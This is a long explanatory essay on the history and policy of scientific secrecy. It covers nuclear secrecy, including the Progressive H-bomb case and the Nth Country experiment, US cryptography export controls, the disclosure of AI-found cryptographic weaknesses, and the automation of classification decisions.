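In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously. In 1942 he searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

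Flerov was right about the Americans, but popular accounts probably give his letter too much credit. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. A spy in London had confirmed Britain's plans in September 1941, and Soviet researchers had learned of American and German nuclear work from a *New York Times* article the year before (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Stalin authorised new research in September 1942 but made it a high priority only after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*.

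Still, Flerov detected the secret by reading journals in a library, while others were stealing documents to confirm it. A gap in publication is informative when readers know what would normally fill it. Suppose a reader thinks the odds of a secret project are 1 to 10, and that silence is 20 times as likely with such a project as without one. Noticing the silence should raise the reader's odds to 2 to 1. The war weakened the signal, since physicists might have stopped publishing because they had moved to radar or other military work. But fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and it disappeared from the journals of several countries.

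Flerov could infer from the gap in publications that a project probably existed, but he could not learn anything about graphite or plutonium from it. Secrecy can therefore protect the details of a finding even after outsiders realize there is something to find. To hide both, reviewers would have to release enough harmless papers that nobody noticed a change. Breit's committee did release papers it considered harmless, but not enough to fool Flerov. Redaction has a similar weakness, because readers of a paper that gives a result but omits the method still learn that a method exists.

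### Information secret from birth

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth report. It covered the general physics, the history of the project and its reasons for trying graphite, including the low neutron absorption that Pegram had asked Fermi to conceal. It did not explain how the Nagasaki bomb was detonated. Soviet scientists learned that from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Publishing the general science while withholding the weapon design was only partly protective. The New York Review of Books lists the Smyth report among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible approaches, and the bombing had already shown them that a bomb would work.

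Congress then made secrecy the default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 version that replaced it, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy, except for data the government has removed from the category. Other information becomes secret only after an authorised official decides that it needs protection, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without ever seeing a government document.

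The rule avoids the delay that let the neptunium letter into print, because nobody has to recognise a danger before the information becomes secret. It also keeps harmless ideas secret until an official releases them. A Federation of American Scientists review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, calls the rule constitutionally questionable.

### The hydrogen bomb article

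The policy's main test came in 1979. In February, *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the information was already public. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

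In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren acknowledged a heavy presumption against prior restraint. He also doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he saw important concepts in it that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by avoiding "blind alleys". To show how long such mistakes can last, he described an elementary oversight in the French team's pre-war equations that other physicists missed for about a year.

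Warren then compared the two possible errors. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but someone could later correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference a "disparity of risk". At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered the parties mediation by a panel including weapons scientists and media representatives. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

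When Judge Robert Warren blocked Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, he weighed the full harm of nuclear annihilation against the harm to the press without estimating how much more likely the article made annihilation. He had found only that publication might help a country that already had considerable industry develop the bomb faster. Because the loss is so large, his reasoning would justify suppression at almost any probability, and it could cover much of nuclear physics. Warren also thought the public would lose little if the technical passages were removed, because people could debate nuclear policy without them. But Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, were trying to show that official secrecy was ineffective, and the technical passages were their evidence.

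The lawsuit also gave away information. To justify the order, Warren stated publicly that Morland's account was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in print. Anyone who later obtained the article would know that a federal judge had vouched for it. By contrast, Knoll told MPR (1979) that the order barred him from saying whether another article was accurate, one that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written about thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries.

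Other newspapers then published the secret information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The restriction had lasted six months and nineteen days, as *The H-Bomb Case* records. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether it could suppress information that a private citizen had worked out independently.

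### The Nth Country experiment

The government already had some evidence of how much a determined reader could learn from unclassified sources. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists with recent PhDs to design a nuclear weapon using only such sources. A third joined the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country experiment, because officials wondered which country would be next to acquire the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint. They still needed security clearances, because anything they designed would be classified as soon as they created it.

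The three physicists finished in about three years. The report concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design from open literature. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also used the laboratory's computers and, unlike the wartime scientists, knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Two internal critics found that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the team's figures, according to the Nuclear Museum, but heavy redaction hides how serious the disagreement was.

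A design is also far from enough to build a weapon. Wellerstein argues in *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material and assembling the device. The National Security Archive agrees that access to this material is still the most significant barrier.

The Energy Department still withholds the list of unclassified publications that the physicists used. Keeping a list of public documents secret could be justified by an argument like the one the government made against *The Progressive*, that scattered public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines them. The experiment gives that argument some support, because everything the physicists needed was in print and it still took them three years to find it, understand it and turn it into a design.

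### Delay or prevention?

The small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence that secrecy worked. Most countries without a bomb have lacked the material, the industry or the wish to build one, and any of these gaps would have stopped them even if every design had been public. Warren overlooked this when he used the fact that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb to dispute the claim that Morland's information was easy to obtain. The Soviet Union is a better test because it wanted a bomb and eventually had the factories to build one.

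Soviet scientists had a design for the atomic bomb long before they had the plutonium to build it. Fuchs supplied a detailed description in June 1945, but a Soviet reactor began producing plutonium only in June 1948, and the first test followed in August 1949. The scientists still had to check everything in the description because they could not be sure it was reliable. If Fuchs had told them nothing, they would have had about three years to work on a design while they waited for plutonium. Better secrecy might have delayed the test, but probably not by the full time they would have needed to work out the design themselves.

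The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that secrecy delayed anyone. Fuchs had passed early American ideas to the Soviet Union, but they were wrong. As Holloway shows in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Soviet designers pursued a similar concept in vain until early 1954, when they found the key idea for themselves. American scientists had found it in the spring of 1951 and kept it secret. A leak could therefore have saved the Soviet designers up to about three years, or less if they had failed to see the idea's importance. Fuchs had given them one of its main ingredients in the 1940s, and neither they nor the Americans saw its significance at the time.

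The record therefore suggests that secrecy can delay a capable rival by months to a few years, but it does not show that withholding information alone ever prevented a country from building a bomb. After the war, the scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept" and that secrecy could at best slightly impede another nuclear power, according to a post reproduced in swansont's *Is Secrecy Worth It?*. They may have undervalued the delay. In 1940 the physicists needed to slow Germany only until the war ended, so even a few months might have mattered. Restricted Data has no such end date, and a country that can produce the material will usually have time to work out the design.

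## What happened when export controls were applied to cryptography?

Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials as well as secret knowledge. Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, needs no scarce materials, so anyone who understands a method and has a computer can use it. This mattered little while governments employed most of the people who worked on codes. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong methods, and the US government tried to restrain them with laws written for weapons and patents.

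### A licence rule for ideas

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires a licence to send listed weapons abroad. The State Department's list of munitions included encryption equipment and software, since armies depend on codes. The licence rules also covered technical data about anything on the list, and they counted disclosing such data to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. As written, the rules could require a professor to get a licence before showing encryption code to a class that included a foreign student.

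In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that authors at its coming conference might break the export rules. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, consulted the university's lawyers and then presented two students' papers himself so that they would not bear the legal risk. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the rules stayed as they were for almost two more decades.

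The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets a defence agency have the Patent Office keep an application secret, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Under both orders, the inventors faced prison if they disclosed their work. The inventors and Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

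### Voluntary review

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted an arrangement that researchers would accept. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

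The effect of the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is hard to measure, because authors who dropped a passage had no reason to announce it. One failure became public. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer who had a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it on the internet. Xerox was less free to refuse the agency's request than a tenured professor would have been, but the review still could not contain the paper because colleagues had already read it.

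Voluntary review also failed to stop other agencies from using their legal powers. In 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the US Army, issued a secrecy order on a method that lets people prove they know a secret without revealing it. The order was meant to keep the method from foreigners, but its inventors were Israelis at the Weizmann Institute who had already lectured on it abroad. The government soon withdrew the order.

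### The exemption for fundamental research

During these disputes, the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was collecting technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell concluded in 1982 that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. In September 1985, President Reagan adopted a policy based on that conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

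The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), provides that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, not proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires control of federally funded work at a university or laboratory, the funding agency should classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Researchers should therefore usually know before they start whether their work will be secret, but agencies must also review existing grants periodically and can classify work already under way.

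A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole. For cryptographers, the important words came at the end of the directive, which allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes", such as the Arms Export Control Act, provide for them. The directive's definition of fundamental research was also partly circular, because work counts as fundamental if its authors would ordinarily publish it, and whether cryptographers could ordinarily publish their code was the point in dispute.

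### Bernstein's program

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a comment on the export rules. Exporters needed a munitions licence for ciphers but not for hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into a cipher.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper describing its method. In August officials replied that Snuffle was a munition. He asked again in 1993, dividing the material into five items so that officials would have to consider the paper separately from the code. They answered that all five were on the munitions list. He appealed within the department and received no reply.

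Bernstein sued in February 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. That June, officials wrote that their decision had covered only the code and that he was free to publish the paper. By their own account, he had gone almost three years without permission to publish a paper they did not want to control, and he learned this only by going to court.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the export licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had no deadline, no clear standards for refusing a licence and no duty to defend a refusal in court, so the scheme lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965.

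By then President Clinton had moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The new rules exempted most published software from licensing, but not encryption. Patel struck them down too, in August 1997. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court in California upheld her decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

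The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The court agreed on 30 September and withdrew the May opinion, so it was no longer binding. Two weeks earlier the administration had announced that it would relax the rules, and it did in January 2000. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein challenged the restrictions that remained, but the government said it did not intend to enforce them against work like his, and the court dismissed the case in 2003. As with the *Progressive* case and, later, Fouchier's Dutch licence, the dispute ended before a higher court settled whether the government could require permission to publish.

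### The book and the disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules by asking the State Department about Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption source code printed at the back. Officials said that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they told him it was a munition. They said the disk was more useful than the printed listing because it held each program in a separate file, ready to compile.

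Karn lost in the district court in 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the law barred courts from reviewing which items the government put on the munitions list, and that the restriction targeted what the code did rather than any idea it conveyed. The transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department and their relaxation in 2000 overtook Karn's appeal.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but not the electronic version. A district judge sided with the government. On 4 April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment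 protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The opinion, which still stands, allows the government to regulate code for what it does if the security interest is strong enough.

The officials had a point about the disk, because copying a long program from a page takes time and introduces errors. But a determined group could still do it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected the printed source code of PGP, an email encryption program that its American publisher had legally exported as a set of books. About 70 people spent more than a thousand hours on it, and they produced a working program that anyone outside the United States could download. A rule that adds that much work does little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

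### Intelligence losses and weak products

The government argued that American companies dominated the software market, and that if they built strong encryption into widely used products, the NSA would be able to read far less foreign traffic. It did not claim that it could keep the mathematics secret. In his order of November 1996, Clinton asserted that encryption exports could harm intelligence gathering even where foreign companies sold comparable products. This is plausible, because most people use whatever protection comes with their software. Outsiders could not judge how much intelligence was at stake, because officials kept the evidence classified.

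Congress asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy, and 13 of the 16 committee members received security clearances and heard classified briefings. Their 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that people could debate the policy adequately without the classified material. It recommended relaxing export controls step by step, and accepted that this would make intelligence work harder. The committee's judgment is better evidence than the claims of either side, since most members had seen the classified material.

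The critics complained mainly that the rules weakened security for ordinary users. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with encryption keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers at his institute to recover the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as many guesses. Some companies sold the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two products, which left Americans less protected as well.

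Under the 2000 rules, anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet after sending the government a copy or its web address. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Sales to embargoed countries remained illegal. Strong encryption then became standard in browsers and later in phones.

Some software still accepted weak, export-length keys for compatibility 15 years after the restriction ended. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern browsers and servers use those keys. Logjam initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

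The government still keeps secret how much intelligence it lost by relaxing the controls. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had responded to the spread of encryption with a large programme to get around it, which included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. This suggests that the government sincerely feared losing access, and that the agency had other ways to get intelligence, some of which weakened commercial security again. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by several years. The harm to users is on record, but nobody has shown publicly how valuable that delay was.

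### The attack on HAWK

Snuffle was a way to protect messages. Deciding whether to publish a way to break a cipher is different, because publication helps attackers but also lets users know they should stop relying on the cipher. Cryptographers usually publish such attacks, and they trust a cipher more the longer it withstands attempts to break it.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist future quantum computers. On 14 May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named it among the nine remaining candidates for a new standard (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher then used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unreleased at the time, to look for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*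 (2026), the model found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

HAWK hides a regular grid of points, called a lattice, in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack was possible if anyone could efficiently find a particular kind of symmetry in the lattice, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the designers had deliberately weakened this version and supplied it as a challenge. Full-size keys remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove the efficiency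 that was HAWK's main attraction.

Anthropic decided how to disclose the attack. It sent the details to HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics to check its findings, and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full paper with demonstration code and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The company describes discussions with the government but does not mention asking for permission. In the mailing-list post it thanked the designers for helping to verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

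Publishing the attack in full was an easy decision. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real messages, and NIST needed to know about the flaw before choosing a standard. The attack would not have stayed secret for long anyway. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. The later result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that person may have benefited from knowing that an attack existed. But Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack with a colleague, thought they had been one modest step short.

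### When the cipher is in use

In the July post, Anthropic's researchers asked what to do if a model broke a system that people relied on. They faced a version of that question in November. On 16 November the company privately gave cryptographers and the US government a set of results on lattices, including a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two standards chosen to withstand quantum computers. It published the results on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take vastly more computation than known methods, which are themselves far out of reach. The group's 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break but have no power over the companies, much like the panel that Breit organised for physics journals in 1940.

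While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They have not published the methods. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems.

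The case for withholding is much stronger here than for HAWK. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and even the two companies expect their own systems to take until the first half of 2027. But a warning without details is hard to act on. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography, was affected. Johnson reports that others feared banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Foreign codebreakers also learned from the warning that there was something to find, as Flerov had from the empty physics journals.

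The government may be doing more than advising. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report that the NSA was reviewing unreleased models and that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research. It is unclear whether all of them did. If the report is right, the NSA is again privately reviewing cryptographic findings, as it did after 1981, but it is now dealing with a few companies, which are easier to persuade than scattered professors. However, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their joint statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

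Moving to the new standards would end the need for this secrecy to protect signatures, since people can replace them. A working antitoxin ended the need for secrecy about type H in the same way. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, so publishing the method even after everyone has changed systems could still expose messages they sent before.

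## Can the judgment be written down as rules?

The NSA can study a few companies' findings one at a time, but most government secrecy involves far too many documents for that. The US classification system therefore splits the work into two stages. In original classification, an authorised official decides for the first time that a kind of information is secret. In derivative classification, someone marks a new document secret because it contains information already ruled secret. A classification guide passes the first decision on to the people marking new documents by listing topics and the secrecy level of each.

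Officials choose a classification level by predicting harm. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Only the president, the vice president and officials they or their designees have authorized can make this original decision, but almost anyone with a security clearance can apply it to a new document.

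The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 officials with original authority in fiscal 2024, 60% fewer than the 4,132 in its *2001 Annual Report*. In 2001, agencies reported about 126 derivative decisions for every original one. In fiscal 2016, they reported 55,206,368 derivative decisions and 39,240 original ones, or about 1,400 to one, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017).

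The 2024 report gives the number of officials but not the number of decisions they made. Earlier counts of derivative decisions are rough. When ISOO inspected one agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, it found that most were email replies or forwards. Even if the totals are several times too high, one original decision, including a mistaken one, can affect hundreds of documents.

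The rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). National Security Council staff began working to overhaul the system in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the office's director still described the order as the source of the rules.

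The guides constrain the people who apply them more than the officials who write them. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, received a briefing marked Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals, then used information from it in a message on a commercial app. He told investigators that, as an original classification authority, he could decide whether classified material still needed protection, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025). An employee with only derivative classification authority would have had to keep the briefing's marking when using the same information.

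### Applying an entry

A classification guide should name the official responsible for it and give each item's classification level, the reason for classifying it, and the date or event that ends the classification. Many guides are themselves classified, but the Federation of American Scientists points to an unclassified one that the Air Force issued in 2007 for a satellite system called the Global Broadcast System.

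Suppose the guide for a similar system classifies the dates of any planned ground station shutdown as Secret until the station is running again, because an enemy could time an attack for the gap. A planner then writes, "Station B will shut down for repairs from 3 to 5 May." The entry plainly covers this sentence, so the planner puts "(S)" in front of the paragraph and "SECRET" at the top and bottom of the page. A block of text on the document lists the planner, the guide and the event that will end the secrecy. The planner does not have to estimate any harm, because the official who wrote the entry has already done so.

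Next the planner writes, "Station B will use its weaker backup transmitter on 12 June." The station is not shutting down, so the entry does not literally apply, but an enemy might find a weak signal almost as useful as no signal. The planner can at least see what to worry about because the guide gives a reason for the entry, and would otherwise have only the word "shutdown" to interpret.

The planner has no authority to make a new kind of information secret, and should ask an official who has it. Under time pressure, the planner may instead interpret the entry too broadly and mark the sentence Secret, or leave it unmarked. Marking it is usually safer for the planner, since a leak would attract more attention than an unnecessary marking. If colleagues then copy the sentence with its marking, the planner's guess starts to look like an official decision.

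Real guides often give less help than this invented one. ISOO examined nine in fiscal 2024 and found eight deficient in some respect. Two did not give a level for each item. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees whom inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

ISOO's inspectors also read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. That figure covers faults of any kind, not just wrong secrecy levels. The most common was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. If the sources aren't listed, nobody can trace a marking back to the decision behind it or tell whether that decision still stands.

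### Where the rules fail

A guide entry can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. The shutdown entry has a built-in end, but an entry about a radio's range may remain long after the manufacturer has advertised the figure. Someone with authority has to notice and change the entry, and many officials with that authority rarely use it. ISOO found one agency where several officials had not made a classification or declassification decision in over a decade, and another where four had made none in nearly 15 years.

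The 2009 order tried to solve this by requiring agencies to review their guides periodically. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against needless secrecy, hoped the reviews would rewrite the "software" of government secrecy. The first review covered 25 agencies and ended in 2012. Agencies cancelled or consolidated 869 of 3,103 guides, as Price (2012) reports in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*.

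That is 28% of the guides, but the share of secrets removed may be different, because consolidating two guides can leave every entry in force. An interim Defense Department report showed large differences between the services: the Navy cancelled 237 of its 820 guides, the Air Force 27 of 283 and the Army 21 of 363. The department did not identify the cancelled guides. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Reports "Impressive Strides" in Updating Classification* notes that some may already have been out of use, in which case cancelling them changed nothing in practice. Counting the entries removed, and the documents they had kept secret, would measure what the review achieved much better.

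Individual rulings can also change the guides. An interagency appeals panel can order the release of information, and agencies must then write the panel's reasoning into their guides, as lower courts follow precedent. In August 2026 ISOO announced that the panel's staff would start requiring agencies to confirm they had done so.

Other failures come from topics that nobody foresaw. A list of dangerous topics from 1939 could hardly have included neptunium, which had not yet been discovered. Officials can write a broader entry, such as "anything that would help an enemy build a weapon", but then each reader has to make the judgment the guide was supposed to supply. Congress chose a broad definition when it created Restricted Data. People who write lists of dangerous pathogens face a similar choice.

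The hardest problem is that facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive together. Suppose Station B's staff rota shows that most of the crew are on leave in the first week of May, and a public contract notice shows that a repair team arrives on the 3rd. Neither document mentions a shutdown, but anyone who reads both can guess its dates. The government argued in its case against *The Progressive* that public facts can become sensitive in this way.

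Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts, and ISOO issued a notice in 2017 to clarify the practice. But they cannot list every dangerous combination in advance. A guide with 100 unclassified topics has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. The person marking a document also sees only that document and perhaps a few others, while an adversary can collect papers from many offices over several years. Even a careful check of each sentence against a guide will miss dangerous combinations that form this way.

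### Learning from old cables

Software might learn the judgment from past decisions instead of following written rules. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, argued that predictive analytics could make classification more consistent. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 that the government had since released. The diplomats who wrote the cables had marked each one Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified.

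The researchers used only information that was available before the diplomat sent the cable. It included the sender and recipient, the subject line, the responsible office, two sets of topic labels and how many times each word appeared in the text. They combined seven statistical models, trained them on two-thirds of the cables and tested them on the rest, repeating the process so that each third was used once for testing.

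The words in the message were the most useful single feature. Sender and recipient alone were enough to identify 95% of the cables with any restriction, but a third of the cables selected this way were unrestricted. Some topics were easy to classify, since cables about arms talks were often secret and those labeled "music" or "meats" almost never were.

Using all the features together, the software found 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives. The paper defines false positives loosely, but the rate seems to be the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. On that reading, for every 1,000 classified cables, the software would find 900, miss 100, and wrongly flag about 110 unclassified ones.

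The result shows that diplomats' decisions followed a fairly stable pattern. The proportion of classified cables barely changed when Jimmy Carter, who had promised a more open foreign policy, became president. The software did noticeably better when the researchers left out cables marked Limited Official Use. Secret and Confidential were defined by expected damage, but diplomats had no such definition for Limited Official Use, which made that label hard to learn.

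The error rates might not apply to an embassy's daily traffic. Archivists had discarded many routine cables about visas, staffing and accounts, so classified cables made up a larger share of the collection than of the original traffic. With more unclassified cables to sort, the software could produce more false alarms for each classified cable it found, unless the routine ones were very easy to recognise.

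### Learning the reviewers' mistakes

Souza and colleagues found that many of the software's apparent errors were mistakes by the diplomats or the record-keepers. Hundreds of the cables that the software had flagged most confidently had the wrong label in the database. One, about Japan's sensitivity to American inspection of its nuclear facilities, was listed as unclassified, although its text showed that it was confidential. In another case, the State Department received a secret report about ceasefire talks in Lebanon and forwarded it to another post as unclassified. A third cable, correctly recorded as unclassified, described what a confidential informant had told diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with security clearances thought the cable would have been highly sensitive at the time.

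In these cases the software was arguably right and the label wrong, but the scoring counted them as false alarms. It also made real mistakes because it lacked context. For example, an ordinary travel booking might be secret only because the traveller was on a sensitive mission, which the text wouldn't show.

Souza and colleagues point out that the consistency of the examples limits how accurate software trained this way can be. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong at random, even a perfect judge would score only 95%. Random mistakes do limited damage to training, since they tend to cancel out over a million cables. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the software learns them and scores well for repeating them.

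Diplomats marked almost 15% of cables about the Middle East secret, compared with about 2% of those about Latin America. The Middle East may have been that much more sensitive, since Washington and Moscow were competing for influence there and the risk of war was high. Diplomats in the region may also have habitually marked too many cables secret. Software trained on their labels would reproduce the difference in either case, and a high score against those labels would not show why the rates differed. To find out, someone would have to judge how much harm releasing a sample of the cables would do, without seeing the original markings.

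The surviving cables were also an unrepresentative sample. The database lacked the text of 22% of secret cables, compared with 6.5% of those with little or no restriction. Only 38% of the texts remained in one special category involving the most senior officials, and the collection contained no Top Secret cables. The software therefore had the fewest examples of the material where a missed hazard could do the most harm.

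Souza and colleagues proposed a system that would suggest a classification level for each new message and apply it unless the sender overrode it. They expected the system to correct itself as people found its errors, but that depends on senders checking the suggestions carefully. If busy senders accepted them unchecked, the system would then be trained on its own output, and an old habit of excess secrecy would look better supported each year. It would be safer to have people classify some messages without seeing the suggestion.

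### What agencies are automating

Some current tools only make human decisions easier to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has put its consolidated guide into a searchable online portal for its staff, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Marking tools in email programs offer ready-made labels and source lines. These tools could prevent many of the clerical errors that ISOO's inspectors found, and employees who had never heard of their agency's guide might come across it. But a planner could not use them to determine whether a weak signal counts as a shutdown.

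Other tools are meant to automate part of the judgment. In May 2025 a research laboratory for the intelligence agencies told the board that it was testing machine-learning models on real data. It hoped to use them in answering freedom-of-information requests, reviewing manuscripts before publication and deciding what to share with foreign governments. In July the CIA demonstrated several tools that speed up its declassification work. The board's report gives no error rates for any of them.

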